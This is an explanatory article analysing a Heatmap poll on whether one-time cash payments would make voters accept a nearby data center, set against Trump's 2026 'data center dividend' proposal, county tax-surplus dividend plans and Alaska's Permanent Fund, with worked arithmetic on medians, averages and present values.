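# The Heatmap poll on cash payments for data centers, and whether Trump's "data center dividend" backfired

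## How paying communities for data centers became an election issue

A data center dividend is money that residents or communities receive because a data center operates near them. The idea became a US election issue in autumn 2026, when President Donald Trump adopted it and urged technology companies to pay the places where they build. By then, voters had turned heavily against data centers, and on 3 November Trump's Republican Party lost the midterm elections. Ten days later, Heatmap, a US energy and climate news outlet, published a poll in which a majority of registered voters said no one-time cash payment would make them accept a data center nearby.

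In *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them*, the article that presented the poll, Holzman wrote that the idea had clearly not stopped the Republicans' losses. The article also quoted a campaigner from a Democratic-allied group, who said that Trump's support for payments had fed voters' sense that the technology sector controls the government. The second claim is stronger, because payments may fail to win people over without doing any damage. The proposal backfired only if it left opposition to data centers, or votes against Republicans, higher than they would have been otherwise. Showing that takes more evidence than a poll in which many people rejected the payments.

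### What the facilities are and why neighbors object

Data centers are large facilities that hold servers, data storage and the other equipment that computers and networks need. Scott (2026) calls them the backbone of the internet in *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government. The United States has about 4,100 data centers, according to a briefing from the Utah Legislature. Most of the current dispute is about the newer, much larger ones that companies build to train and run AI systems. A typical one may use about as much electricity as 100,000 homes, according to the same briefing.

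That demand explains the complaint about electricity bills. TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* reported that 53% of respondents in a May 2026 Heatmap survey blamed data centers for rising electricity costs, up from 28% nine months earlier. Water use is another grievance. A medium-sized facility can use 110 million gallons a year for cooling, roughly the needs of 1,000 households, according to an Environmental and Energy Study Institute estimate cited in The New Republic's *Trump Promises to Hand Out More Cash*. Neighbors also complain about noise, light, traffic and the amount of land these campuses take. In Box Elder County, Utah, one project won approval for about 40,000 acres, more than twice the area of Manhattan, before its backer gave way to protests and agreed to roughly halve it, News Ghana reported. Developers also seek confidentiality agreements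 with local officials, and Brookings, the Washington think tank, says opaque negotiations, distrust and misinformation contribute to opposition. Money could offset a higher electricity bill, but it is less clear what it could do about noise or a deal that officials negotiated in private.

### A year of falling support

In the autumn of 2025, American voters were about evenly split on having a data center built near them. Heatmap Pro, the outlet's data service, told a national sample that data centers house the servers behind the internet, apps and artificial intelligence, and then asked, "Would you support or oppose a data center being built near where you live?" Support was 44% and opposition was 42%. When Heatmap asked 2,091 registered voters the same question in February 2026, support had fallen to 28% and opposition had risen to 52%.

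The next two surveys found much stronger public opposition. The polling firm Embold Research surveyed 4,118 registered voters for Heatmap between 15 and 28 May. It found that 71% of the sample were opposed, including 55% who were "strongly" opposed. Embold surveyed 2,045 registered voters between 8 and 13 August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opposition had risen to 75%, and strong opposition to 61%, Common Dreams reported. Press accounts differ in minor ways, by a point on some of the earlier figures and on whether the first survey took place in August or September 2025.

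Between autumn and February, support fell by 16 points while opposition rose by only 10, so many former supporters seem to have become unsure before they became opponents. Heatmap reported that the gap between support and opposition swung by 49 points in nine months, which implies that support in May was still around 24%, only a little below February. Most of the 19-point rise in opposition from February to May must then have come from people who had been undecided. A change in how the survey handled "not sure" answers could also produce part of this pattern. The latest rise in opposition, from 71% to 75%, is small, though somewhat larger than sampling error alone would explain.

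The opposition was awkward for Republicans because it included many of their own voters, especially in rural areas. In February, Heatmap found that net support for data centers was minus 20 points among rural Republicans, against minus 8 among Republicans in cities and suburbs. In May, 63% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 objected to a nearby data center, against 78% of those who had voted for Kamala Harris. By August, opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans and by 63 points among rural voters of all parties. Rural counties have the land that developers want, and they are also where the party most needs to keep voters enthusiastic.

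A separate October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found a similar level of opposition, with 72% of adults against a new data center in their community, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported. Opposition had already reached three-quarters of voters by mid-August, some six weeks before Trump first spoke of a dividend, so his proposal did not create that opposition, whatever other effect it had.

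Local politics had followed the polls, and by August Heatmap Pro had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data center construction. In the small town of Festus, Missouri, four council members lost their seats for supporting a $6 billion project, according to OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026). New York also adopted a one-year moratorium on projects of 50 megawatts or more, and the Republican governor of Texas stopped approvals for roughly 1,800 proposed facilities over worries about the grid, as Business Today's *'MAKE DEALS, and get them built'* reported.

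### From a think tank's plan to a presidential post

Trump first responded to these concerns by addressing electricity bills. In his State of the Union address in February, he promised to make the major technology companies pay for new power plants to supply their data centers. A voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge followed in March, and companies that joined agreed to cover the cost of bringing power to their sites. In the weeks before he turned to dividends, he also called people who resist data centers "backwards and poor".

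Some developers were already offering money by then, though they didn't call it a "dividend". On 24 June NorthPoint Development, which plans a campus in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, announced grants of $10,000 for each eligible household, according to The Western Journal's *'Pay the Community'*. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a technology policy think tank in Washington, provided a rationale and a name for such payments. Its report of 9 September proposed that counties hosting data centers use their surplus tax revenue to make yearly payments to households. It used Alaska's Permanent Fund as a model, which sends residents checks from the state's income on oil, gas and minerals. Sam Lyman, the institute's head of research, argued on grounds of fairness that developers in Silicon Valley should not be the only people to grow rich from AI, in Fox News' *Can 'Data Center Dividends' Help Rural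 Americans Cash In*.

Trump used the word "dividend" on 29 September, the day he hosted technology executives at the White House. He told reporters that people would benefit directly, perhaps through bonuses for teachers or payments to residents, and said "you could call it a dividend because a dividend sounds right." He did not say how large the payments would be or how he would make sure anyone received them. Holzman says Trump picked up a concept that the institute was among the first to promote.

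In an interview published on 19 October, Trump cited a case in which every resident had received $10,000, according to the Greek technology outlet Infocom. Raw Story's *Trump claim shredded as demonstrably false by local TV station* (2026) reports that he told a Detroit television station these residents were neighbors of a data center in Louisiana. The state's economic development agency and people who live next to the project said that no such payments exist. Raw Story, writing on 28 October, dates the Detroit interview to Monday of that week, so either Trump made the claim twice or one of the dates is wrong. The sum matches NorthPoint's offer in Pennsylvania, but no household there could have received the money yet, because the grants are due when the first building receives its certificate of occupancy, which the company expects in late 2027.

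On 21 October, thirteen days before the election, Trump put the idea in writing on Truth Social, his social media platform. He wrote that companies that wanted their data centers to be popular should "pay the community, and/or individuals within the community, a 'dividend.'" He said he had watched facilities go from highly unpopular to extremely popular once the parties struck a financial deal, and he ended by telling developers to "MAKE DEALS, and get them built!!!" He also wrote that new large data centers "are mandated by me to make their own electricity" and to give or sell any surplus to the community or the grid.

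The White House's rapid-response account presented the posts as an order, but no executive order, directive or regulation came with them, Infocom reported, citing AOL. EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026) found no payment amount, eligibility rules, funding method or timetable in the dividend post, and no named project or deal to support the claim about changed minds. That same month, the federal energy regulator had rejected efforts to make data centers secure their own generation in the country's largest grid system. So in the last two weeks of the campaign, voters had only advice to companies, and no household could tell from it what, if anything, it would receive.

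On 3 December, Trump signed a federal law requiring data centers that connect to the grid from that date to pay the full cost of their electric service. States may charge them more than it costs to serve them and pass the surplus to other customers, according to Altcoinlog's *Trump signs law making crypto miners pay for grid expansion* (2026). That could lower bills across a state, but it differs from paying cash to the people who live near a data center.

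In the midterms on 3 November, voters in dozens of localities also decided on data center restrictions, nearly all of which passed. Heatmap published its article on 13 November, but the survey behind it took place in early to mid-October, before the Truth Social post. Respondents may have heard Trump's remark of 29 September, but they could not have been reacting to the post or the wider coverage that followed.

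### Four kinds of payment under one word

The phrase "the community, and/or individuals" covers nearly every arrangement that developers and local governments had tried or proposed. These arrangements differ in who pays, how often they pay, and whether residents receive the money directly.

Developer cash is the simplest arrangement. The company pays each household out of its own funds, as NorthPoint proposed in Hazle Township, usually once and only if the project goes ahead. Under the Bitcoin Policy Institute's plan, the company pays its ordinary local taxes, and the county returns part of the surplus to households every year. The developer need not pay more than it already owes, and the checks continue as long as the revenue does, but the county can't use that money for other purposes, such as cutting tax rates or repairing roads.

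Other offers lower residents' bills instead of paying them cash. In De Soto, Kansas, the developer Digital Realty has proposed giving neighbors of its planned campus credits of $1,000 a year for ten years. Holzman describes them as tax credits, while Infocom describes them as credits on both utility bills and property tax. They would total $10,000, the same as the Hazle grant.

Community funds go to a locality as a whole, often through a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises money, facilities or limits on a project's harm. An agreement that Frederick County, Maryland, announced on 1 September would have brought $110 million from the developer Catellus. The largest items that press reports listed were $40 million for a community center and $30 million to renovate an elementary school. The volunteer fire company would have received $1 million for a new engine.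 Developers can also combine community funds with payments to households. NorthPoint's $10,000 household grants, which made the news, are part of a $165 million package. Most of that money would go to the township, which would receive $7 million a year for 15 years, or $105 million.

Some in the industry use the term "dividend" more broadly. Marc Boroditsky, chief revenue officer of the AI infrastructure firm Nebius, said that companies already pay one in other forms, such as investment in education and job development, according to TechRadar's *Trump says data centers should pay locals to get them on side*. That definition is so broad that it would cover almost any data center. The term does not cover the $5,000 checks that Trump promised Americans if Republicans kept both houses of Congress, a separate pledge from the same campaign that Boston 25 News' *Gimmick or giveback?* describes.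 Those checks had nothing to do with living near a data center, although a voter who half-followed the news in October could understandably have confused the two.

Heatmap's question about money concerned only one of these forms, a single cash payment.

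## What the Heatmap poll asked and what its numbers show

In early to mid-October 2026, as part of a broader survey, Heatmap asked 2,500 registered voters what one-time cash payment, if any, they would accept in exchange for a data center near them. Respondents could write in any figure up to $999,999 or say that no amount would be enough. Heatmap was in effect asking people to state what economists call their "willingness to accept", the smallest sum for which they would put up with something unwanted.

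A majority said no amount would be enough. Holzman reported that among those who named a sum, the median was around $10,000, so roughly half of them would have accepted that much or less. The average was much higher, at $146,000, because some respondents wrote in the maximum.

### Details missing from the article

The article's text describes the refusal share only as "a majority". That could mean 51% or 80%, and many conclusions from the poll depend on the exact figure. A share in the fifties or low sixties seems most likely, because Holzman called the result shocking and would probably have written "two-thirds" or "three-quarters" if the share had been that high. This is only a guess based on how journalists tend to write.

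The text also doesn't name the polling firm or give a margin of error, though Heatmap disclosed both for earlier surveys. The margin was about 1.6 points in May, according to News Ghana's *Seven In Ten Americans Now Oppose Nearby Data Centers*. NationofChange reported a margin of 2.3 points in August, when Embold surveyed people by text message and web questionnaire. A sample of 2,500 collected in the same way would have a margin of roughly 2 points. Fewer than 1,250 people named a sum, so the margin for percentages of that group would be 3 points or more.

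The missing party breakdown matters more for the political argument. In August, opponents of a nearby data center outnumbered supporters by 75 points among Democrats, 65 among independents and 43 among Republicans. If willingness to take money follows the same pattern, Republicans were more open to it than the national result suggests, and most of them may have named a sum. Trump's proposal might then have appealed to his own voters even though a majority of the electorate rejected the idea.

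Holzman also paraphrases the question instead of quoting it, so it is somewhat unclear what respondents thought they were pricing. "Near" could mean across the road or ten miles away. Respondents may have imagined a payment to each person or to each household, which matters because a couple who each want $10,000 are asking for twice what NorthPoint offered a household in Hazle Township.

### What the dollar figures imply

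If slightly under half of voters named a sum, and half of those named $10,000 or less, then about a quarter of all voters would take $10,000, or some 600 of the 2,500 people surveyed. The number would be lower if more people refused. It could also be higher, because people like round numbers. If many respondents wrote exactly $10,000, the median would still be $10,000, but well over half of those who named a sum would accept that amount.

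Some of that quarter probably supported a nearby data center already, since supporters have little reason to turn down a check. In August, 4% of voters strongly supported one and 11% somewhat supported one, according to *Local Data Centers Face Opposition, New Surveys Show*. If all of these supporters named $10,000 or less, they would account for 15 of the 25 percentage points, and the payment would have won over only about 10% of all voters. The true figure may be higher, because people who would accept a data center for nothing may still ask for a large check when asked to name a price.

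The average is a poor guide to what a typical person wants, but it does put a limit on how many people wrote the maximum. Call their share of those who named a sum *p*. Their answers alone add *p* × $999,999 to the average, and the whole average is $146,000, so *p* cannot be more than 14.6%. It would be that high only if everyone else had written zero. If the others averaged $20,000, the calculation is:

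*p* × 999,999 + (1 − *p*) × 20,000 = 146,000

This gives a *p* of about 13%, or about 10% if the others averaged $50,000. In either case, at most about 7% of all voters wrote the maximum, but with *p* at 13% their answers make up almost nine-tenths of the average.

The $146,000 average therefore depended heavily on the limit Heatmap chose. If the limit had been $9,999,999 and the people who entered the maximum had entered that instead, the average would have been about $1.3 million, with no change in the median. *Data Center Public Sentiment*, an unsigned analysis, covers 2,523 responses to a survey on data centers that had no limit. One person entered a number more than 300 digits long, and 141 people asked for over $1 billion. After the analyst removed every answer above $1 billion, the average was still $21 million. It fell to about $98,000 when the analyst removed answers above $1 million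 and counted supporters as asking for nothing.

Some people who wrote $999,999 may have meant it, while others may have been joking or using the number to refuse. In the unsigned analysis, one strong opponent of data centers asked for minus one dollar, which the analyst took to mean that nothing would buy that person's support. If every maximum answer in Heatmap's poll was a refusal, a refusal share of 52% would rise to about 58%.

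The table splits 100 voters by answer for three possible refusal rates. It assumes that, of those who named a sum, half wrote $10,000 or less and 13% wrote the maximum.

| Refuse any sum (assumed) | Name $10,000 or less | Name more than $10,000 but less than the maximum | Name $999,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 70 | 15 | 11 | 4 |

Even in the first row, raising the offer from $10,000 to just under $1 million wins only 18 more voters in every 100, at almost a hundred times the cost per person. No amount wins a majority. If residents resembled the national sample and acted as they answered, a developer who needed most of them to consent could not get that consent with a one-time payment of any size. Neither condition is certain, because places differ and respondents who refused a payment gave up no real money. The article's headline, that developers can't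 pay people enough, also leaves out the large minority who did name a price.

### A university survey from June

Holzman wrote that Heatmap believed this was the first independent poll by a news organization on direct payments for data centers. Researchers at the University of Virginia's National Security Institute had already published a similar survey, the *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), on 17 June. It surveyed more than 3,200 American adults, of whom 65% opposed a data center in their local area. It asked the 2,642 people who were opposed or had no opinion to imagine a technology company negotiating a deal with their local government that would give every resident a one-time tax rebate. It asked them what rebate would make them willing to say they supported the project.

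The median answer was again $10,000, and 22% would accept only a payment above $1 million. But the institute attributes its median to all non-supporters, whereas Heatmap's covers only the people who named a sum. Taken at face value, the Virginia result means that half of the 2,642 non-supporters would switch sides for $10,000 or less. That half is about 41% of everyone surveyed, and adding existing supporters brings acceptance to nearly 60%. The comparable estimate from Heatmap's poll is about 25%.

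Part of this gap may come from how the institute handled people for whom no payment would be enough. The institute mentions them in its summary but does not explain whether they count toward the median. In *Data Center Public Sentiment*, whose figures resemble the institute's, the price question was optional and some respondents left it blank. A median that leaves out both groups would make non-supporters look more willing to accept money than they are.

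The wording probably mattered too. Heatmap offered "no amount" as an explicit answer, while the institute asked under what conditions people would support the project, which assumes that such conditions exist. Someone who dislikes the idea can choose "no amount" if it is offered, but may write down a number if it isn't. Heatmap's format is better at identifying firm refusals, though it also lets people who have never thought about a price avoid naming one. The Virginia question described a rebate that everyone would receive through a deal with local government, which may have sounded fairer than a cash payment. Opinion also hardened over the summer, and the institute surveyed all adults instead of registered voters. Any of these differences could have moved the result, so it would be unwise to treat Heatmap's majority as a fixed fact about how Americans respond to money.

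The Virginia researchers also found that non-supporters with higher incomes wanted more money in exchange for their support. The median was $10,000 for those with household incomes below $75,000, $25,000 for those between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 for those above that. The same payment should therefore persuade more people in poorer places. The institute calculated that even at $10,000 per resident, a rebate for everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million.

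### Comparing refusal with opposition in August

In August, 75% of voters opposed a nearby data center when Heatmap asked its standard question, which doesn't mention money. If fewer than 75% refused payment in October, some people who oppose data centers may accept one if they are paid.

The possible size of this group depends on the missing refusal share. In August, 25% of voters either supported a nearby data center or were unsure. If opinion had not changed by October and all of these people named a sum, a refusal share of 52% would mean that at least 23% of voters were opponents who named a sum. That minimum would fall to 15% with a refusal share of 60%, and to 5% with a refusal share of 70%. Any refusal share below 61% would also mean that some strong opponents named a sum, since 61% of voters were strongly opposed in August. Not all of these sums would be affordable, because the group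 could include many of the people who asked for $999,999.

However, the two surveys can't establish that cash changed anyone's mind. The respondents were different people, surveyed about two months apart, and opposition may have changed in the meantime. The surveys also measured different things, since a person can accept compensation for a project and still oppose it. August respondents could say they were unsure, while the October answers Holzman describes were either a dollar amount or a refusal.

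Polls on data centers also vary a lot when none of them mentions payment. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reported 61% opposition among 1,320 adult citizens in June and July. In late August, YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reported opposition about ten points lower than Heatmap had found earlier that month. A Decision Desk poll conducted by SurveyMonkey found 69% opposition, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*. Some of this variation reflects real change over the summer, and the rest comes from differences in samples and questions. If 60% of voters refused money in October, that result would differ from Heatmap's August result by 15 points, about as much as Annenberg's figure does.

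Asking the same people both questions would be much more informative. Heatmap could then see how many opponents named a price, what they asked for, and whether strong opponents differed from mild ones. The October survey covered other subjects and may have included the standard question, but Holzman's text doesn't include this comparison.

### What respondents may already have heard

By the time of the poll, Trump had spoken of a dividend but had not yet posted about it, and a $10,000 payment was already in the news. The Sunday Dispatch's *Project Hazlenut developer anounces $165 million community benefits package proposal* covered NorthPoint's household grants in June. The Wall Street Journal brought the offer national attention on 27 September, and two days later PhillyVoice's *A data center developer is offering $10,000 payments* (2026) reported that it covered roughly 4,500 households.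 Entrepreneur's headline, *Would You Take a $10,000 Check*, was almost the same question that Heatmap was about to ask voters.

Respondents who had seen these stories may have chosen $10,000 because they remembered it. Psychologists call this effect "anchoring", where a number people have recently seen shifts their own estimates toward it. But the Virginia survey also had a median of $10,000, and the institute published it a week before NorthPoint announced the grants, which makes anchoring less necessary as an explanation. People may find $10,000 a natural round figure for a large but believable check. Some anchoring in October is still possible, especially since the two medians describe different groups.

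The coverage could also have affected refusals. PhillyVoice and Entrepreneur both reported that many Hazle residents were unpersuaded, so people who learned of the offer from those articles also learned that others were turning it down. Heatmap's article does not report how many respondents had heard of Hazle Township or Trump's remark, so readers cannot compare them with respondents who had heard of neither.

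### Payments and offers the question left out

Heatmap asked only about a single cash payment, so the poll does not show how voters would respond to a yearly check. Lyman, of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, raised this objection when Holzman showed him the findings. Someone who would refuse $10,000 once might accept $1,000 a year for as long as the data center operates, particularly if they expect the noise or higher bills to last that long. The poll also did not ask about lower electricity bills, property tax credits, or money for a school or fire company. People uncomfortable taking cash for themselves might welcome any of these, but some opponents would surely refuse them too.

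Holzman's description of the question does not mention Trump either. To measure the effect of his name, Heatmap would have had to split respondents at random, attribute the payment to Trump for only one half, and compare the two halves' answers. To test for a backfire, it would have had to tell one randomly chosen group about a payment and not the other, ask both whether they supported the data center, and check whether opposition was higher in the group that had heard about the money. Heatmap couldn't detect a backfire because it asked people to set a price and had no comparison group that heard nothing about payment.

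The University of Virginia researchers have since used a design closer to this. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes an experiment in which they randomly assigned people to four conditions and measured their opinions before and after, to learn which kinds of investment the public would prefer from developers. This design can detect a fall in support as well as a rise, although the projects are still imaginary.

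Heatmap's respondents were also putting a price on a hypothetical data center. They had no site plan to inspect and no company record to check, and they did not know how their neighbors would react if they took the money. Residents with a real offer can find out much of this before they decide, and they may also be able to negotiate the terms.

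## The case that payments can win acceptance

Advocates of payments argue that rural residents resist data centers partly because they get so little from them, and that counties could change this with tax money the facilities already produce. There is some evidence for the first claim. In *Why Better‑off Cities and Towns See More Benefits From Data Centers*, Yue and Zeng (2026) tracked counties before and after their first data center opened and compared them with similar counties that had none. In metropolitan counties, employment rose by about 4.1% and wages by 5.5%. In less populous counties, the gains were negligible, probably because they have fewer of the contractors, suppliers and skilled workers that a data center hires.

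Tax revenue doesn't depend on having those workers nearby. NetChoice's *Kentucky Top Lines* (2026), from a trade association of internet companies, estimates that one 400-megawatt data center in Kentucky would bring in $290 million to $435 million in local taxes over two years of construction and ten of operation. It also estimates that data centers generate 13 to 26 times as much local revenue as the public services they use cost, compared with about 4 times for manufacturing. NetChoice has an interest in reporting high ratios, but some gap is plausible, since a site with about 200 permanent workers adds few children to the local schools. A rural county could therefore gain few jobs from a data center and still collect a lot of new tax revenue.

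### Paying out the county's surplus

The Bitcoin Policy Institute wrote its plan for county commissioners, the officials who have to approve projects while their voters protest. Sam Lyman explained the plan in Heatmap's *The Case for a Data Center Dividend* (2026). The county would first set aside part of the data center's taxes for schools, public safety and infrastructure, then distribute the rest, which Lyman expects to be tens of millions of dollars. He thinks a check or direct deposit would work best, but a county could also offer credits against property taxes and utility bills, or endow scholarships.

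Lyman says rural counties "are sitting on a proverbial gold mine" but have no public mechanism for getting the most out of it. He argues for cash because families notice it. A resident whose county repaves a road or holds down the tax rate may never connect that with the data center, but a yearly check makes the connection obvious.

In the Times Leader's *Cash benefits from data centers are a good faith benefit*, Debbie Jennings of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation makes a similar case for NorthPoint's offer in Hazle Township. She argues that residents expect a data center to bring some benefit but can't tell how extra tax revenue will affect them personally. Cash, she says, treats everyone equally and lets each household decide how to use it. She rejects the word "bribe" because she sees the money as compensation for unwanted effects that nobody can yet measure, and the developer isn't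 asking for political support in return.

That last point is probably her best, because it treats the payment as something like insurance. A household can't know how much noise it will hear or what will happen to its view, and the money covers some of that risk. But Jennings also tells residents to leave air quality and water out of their calculations, and says the evidence doesn't support predictions of destruction. A more harmless project leaves less to compensate, so a skeptical neighbor may wonder why the developer is offering $10,000.

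### How Alaska pays its dividend

The institute's model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which Alaskans created in 1976 to save part of the state's oil wealth. The state invests the money and has paid residents more than $33 billion in yearly dividends since 1982, according to Commonwealth North, an Alaskan public affairs forum. The checks now come from investment earnings, not directly from oil sales. Those earnings also pay for state services and have become the state's main source of revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). Dividends and services compete for the same money. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *FY26 Budget* shows total dividends falling from $914.3 million to $685.3 million. Each check was $1,000, the smallest since 1982 after adjusting for inflation, as the Juneau Empire reported. At a Commonwealth North forum, four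 of the five speakers argued that the dividend in its current form is incompatible with a working state government.

Alaska has sent residents a share of local wealth for more than 40 years, which was possible because it saved money. Under the institute's plan, the county would instead pay out its surplus each year, so the checks would shrink or end if the data center closed or the operator stopped replacing its servers. A county could copy Alaska more closely by building a fund first, but residents would have to wait for their checks, and few commissioners facing angry voters could wait long enough. For example, a county with 5,000 households would need a $450 million fund to pay each household $4,500 a year indefinitely, if its investments earned 5% above inflation. With a surplus of $22.5 million a year, the county would take about 14 years to build that fund, if it paid no dividends in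 the meantime.

### Where $4,500 to $8,900 a household could come from

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Surplus Tax Revenue from a Single Data Center Could Pay Every Household* (2026) puts the dividend in a rural county at $4,500 to $8,900 per household a year, without higher taxes. The arithmetic behind any such figure is simple:

dividend = (*V* × *r* × (1 − *a*) − *S*) ÷ *H*

Here *V* is the data center's market value, *a* is the share of that value the county exempts from tax, and *r* is the local property tax rate. Local government spends *S* of the revenue on schools, safety and infrastructure, and *H* is the number of households.

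Estimates for other places provide plausible inputs, though the institute may have used different ones. *Introducing DataCenterAtlas.org*, a Substack post by rickecon, values a 1.5-gigawatt data center in Box Elder County, Utah, at $14.7 billion, or $9.8 billion per gigawatt. With a 75% exemption, the data center would pay $37.1 million a year in property tax, so the full bill would be about $148 million, or 1% of its value.

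A county with 5,000 households that exempts nothing and spends half the revenue on services would need a surplus of $22.5 million to pay each household $4,500. It would have to collect $45 million, which requires a data center worth $4.5 billion, or about 460 megawatts at Utah's value per gigawatt. A dividend of $8,900 would require a site worth $8.9 billion, or about 910 megawatts. Companies are planning campuses of this size, so a small county with a very large data center could pay dividends in the institute's range.

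NetChoice's Kentucky estimate is somewhat less generous. After the schools take their share, the 400-megawatt site it models would leave roughly $12 million to $21 million a year while operating. That would pay between 2,700 and 4,700 households $4,500 each, but only if the county spent none of it on police or roads.

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time and keeps the same two data centers, worth $4.5 billion and $8.9 billion.

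| County | Yearly dividend per household |
|---|---|
| 5,000 households, no exemption, half of revenue spent on services | $4,500 to $8,900 |
| 50,000 households, same spending in dollars | $450 to $890 |
| 5,000 households, 75% exemption, half of the remaining revenue spent on services | about $1,100 to $2,200 |
| 5,000 households, 75% exemption, same spending in dollars | nothing |
| 50,000 households, 75% exemption, half of the remaining revenue spent on services | about $110 to $220 |

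The number of households matters most, because a data center's surplus doesn't grow with the population around it. The National Security Institute estimated $240 million for a median-sized county, at $10,000 a resident, which implies 24,000 residents, or perhaps 9,600 households. In that county, the same two data centers would pay about $2,300 to $4,600 per household. Most Americans live in much larger counties, where a single site could fund only very small payments to each household.

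Berkeley County, West Virginia, is one of these. The state treasurer expects data center taxes of about $62.4 million there, according to The Western Journal's *Oops*. Even if the county could pay out all of it, a $4,500 dividend would reach fewer than 14,000 households, well under half of those in the county. A populous county can fund more payments if it has many data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, collects about $895 million a year from them, according to NetChoice's *How are Data Centers Updating Community Infrastructure* (2026), but it has used the money for services and lower taxes, not checks.

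A tax exemption can reduce the dividend just as much. If spending on schools and roads doesn't shrink with the revenue, a 75% exemption eliminates the whole surplus and leaves a shortfall, as the fourth row shows. The plan therefore suits counties that gave developers no large property tax break, and these may now be common. Walczak, a tax analyst, told the Fort Worth Star-Telegram that communities often waived much of the property tax a decade or so ago but are much less likely to do so today. At least 38 states still offer sales tax exemptions, but these cost a county less under a plan that relies on property tax.

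Another reason for caution is that where counties tax servers as property, the dividend lasts only while the operator keeps replacing them. Fortune (2026) reported a Tax Foundation finding that the operator of a $5 billion data center could easily spend more than $1 billion a year on machinery and equipment.

County commissioners may also control less of the revenue than the plan assumes. In rural West Virginia, they receive an average of 40.5% of the regular property tax, and nearly all the rest goes to schools, according to the West Virginia State Treasurer's Office. In Texas, about three-quarters of data center property tax goes to school districts, according to a study for a business group described in Trapnell's *How Data Centers Could Deliver $5 Billion Windfall for Texans by 2028*. With the Texas split, the first row of the table would fall to between $2,250 and $4,450, before the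 county paid for anything else. A larger dividend would require schools to give up money or the state to change how it divides the tax.

### What Trump and the industry say

Lyman argues that a dividend could give residents a reason to accept data centers. Trump goes further, saying he has already seen financial deals make unpopular projects popular. To support that claim, he would need to name a place where residents' opinions improved after they learned of a deal. A project going ahead after a deal doesn't show this, because officials may approve it while residents still object.

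He has also promised residents lower taxes from the same facilities. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Urges Data Center Companies To Pay Communities A 'Dividend'* quotes him telling TIME, "They're going to lower your taxes." Those tax cuts and a dividend would both come out of the county's surplus, unless developers paid the dividend with their own money, as Trump's post seems to suggest. In the same interview he said that he liked data centers in his county but didn't necessarily want one right next to his house, which is roughly the problem a dividend has to solve.

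The industry said little publicly about Trump's post. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to The Western Journal. Marc Boroditsky of Nebius gave the most favorable response, though he didn't commit the company to paying anyone. He told CNBC that Nebius was "100% in principle" open to discussing investments in local communities. He also said he could imagine a more direct economic benefit for residents and called Trump's concept "not crazy", TechRadar reported.

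Other companies were offering to share AI's gains at about the same time. La Nación's *Por qué Trump dijo que las empresas deberían pagar un “dividendo* reports that Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public good, and that Elon Musk promised one SpaceX share to every child in the United States. Neither pledge offers anything extra to people who live near a data center, so neither gives a town a reason to accept one.

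The investor Shay Boloor argued that paying residents and generating power on site could cost the largest technology companies far less than another year of delay. Carbon Direct, a climate consultancy, found in July that community opposition had delayed, stalled or forced the withdrawal of at least 46 projects with $170 billion in announced investment, Asianet Newsable reported. That averages about $3.7 billion per project. Paying $10,000 to each of the roughly 4,500 households in NorthPoint's offer would cost about $45 million, or 1.2% of that average. If a year's delay cost 5% of the investment, or $185 million, the payments would need to cut the chance of that delay by about 25 percentage points to be worth making.

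A company could therefore sensibly offer money even if it expected most residents to refuse. It may only need to persuade enough people to win a close council vote or avoid a lawsuit, which is much easier than making data centers popular. A national poll in which a majority refuses payment doesn't rule that out. This reasoning assumes that the offer increases support. If it angers residents instead, the company could spend $45 million and still face a longer delay.

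### What the advocates stand to gain

The institute, which describes itself as nonpartisan, has ties to businesses that would benefit from fewer local fights over data centers. It began as a cryptocurrency think tank. Lyman was public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital asset and AI infrastructure company, and then chief speechwriter to Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, before joining the institute in March, according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026). Trump also has a financial interest. His 2026 disclosures show purchases of millions of dollars of stock in Oracle, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and other technology companies, The New Republic reported.

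These interests don't make the arithmetic wrong, but they may help explain why the plan would have developers pay nothing beyond the taxes they already owe. A group representing host communities might have started by asking for more.

The institute has also tried to discredit the opposition. According to Heatmap, many AI supporters cite the institute's research when they claim that foreign influence is driving resistance to large data centers. A yearly check makes sense if people object because they bear the burdens and get little back, but it is a poor answer to foreign propaganda. Both explanations could be true of different people, but a resident who has heard that foreigners are behind the protests may not see the institute's offer as a sign of respect.

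### Lyman's answer to the poll

Lyman objected mainly that the Heatmap poll asked about a one-time payment, when he wants counties to pay dividends "in perpetuity". He also told Holzman that the answers showed how emotional the debate had become and that "there's still a lot of education to be done" about what data centers do. He partly blamed AI executives, saying their "irresponsible rhetoric" had added to people's fears of being left out of the future economy. He thinks a dividend gives people a material stake in that economy.

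He is right that a yearly payment is worth far more than a single one of the same size. Economists compare the two by calculating a present value, the sum today that is worth as much as a series of later payments. With a yearly payment *D*, an interest rate *i* and *n* years, the formula is:

present value = *D* × (1 − (1 + *i*)^−*n*) ÷ *i*

At 5% interest, $4,500 a year for 20 years is worth about $56,000 today, and $4,500 a year forever is worth $90,000. Even the lower end of the institute's range is worth several times NorthPoint's $10,000 grant. Some people in the poll who asked for more than $10,000 would presumably find the annual payments enough if they believed the checks would keep coming.

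The reply is weaker for the majority who refused. At 5% interest, the poll's $999,999 limit would pay about $50,000 a year indefinitely, more than five times the institute's highest estimate. Someone who wanted more than $10,000 in total could have asked for it, and those who chose "no amount" turned down far more than any county is likely to pay. Even in the most favorable case above, a dividend large enough to satisfy everyone who named less than the maximum would win only 42% of voters.

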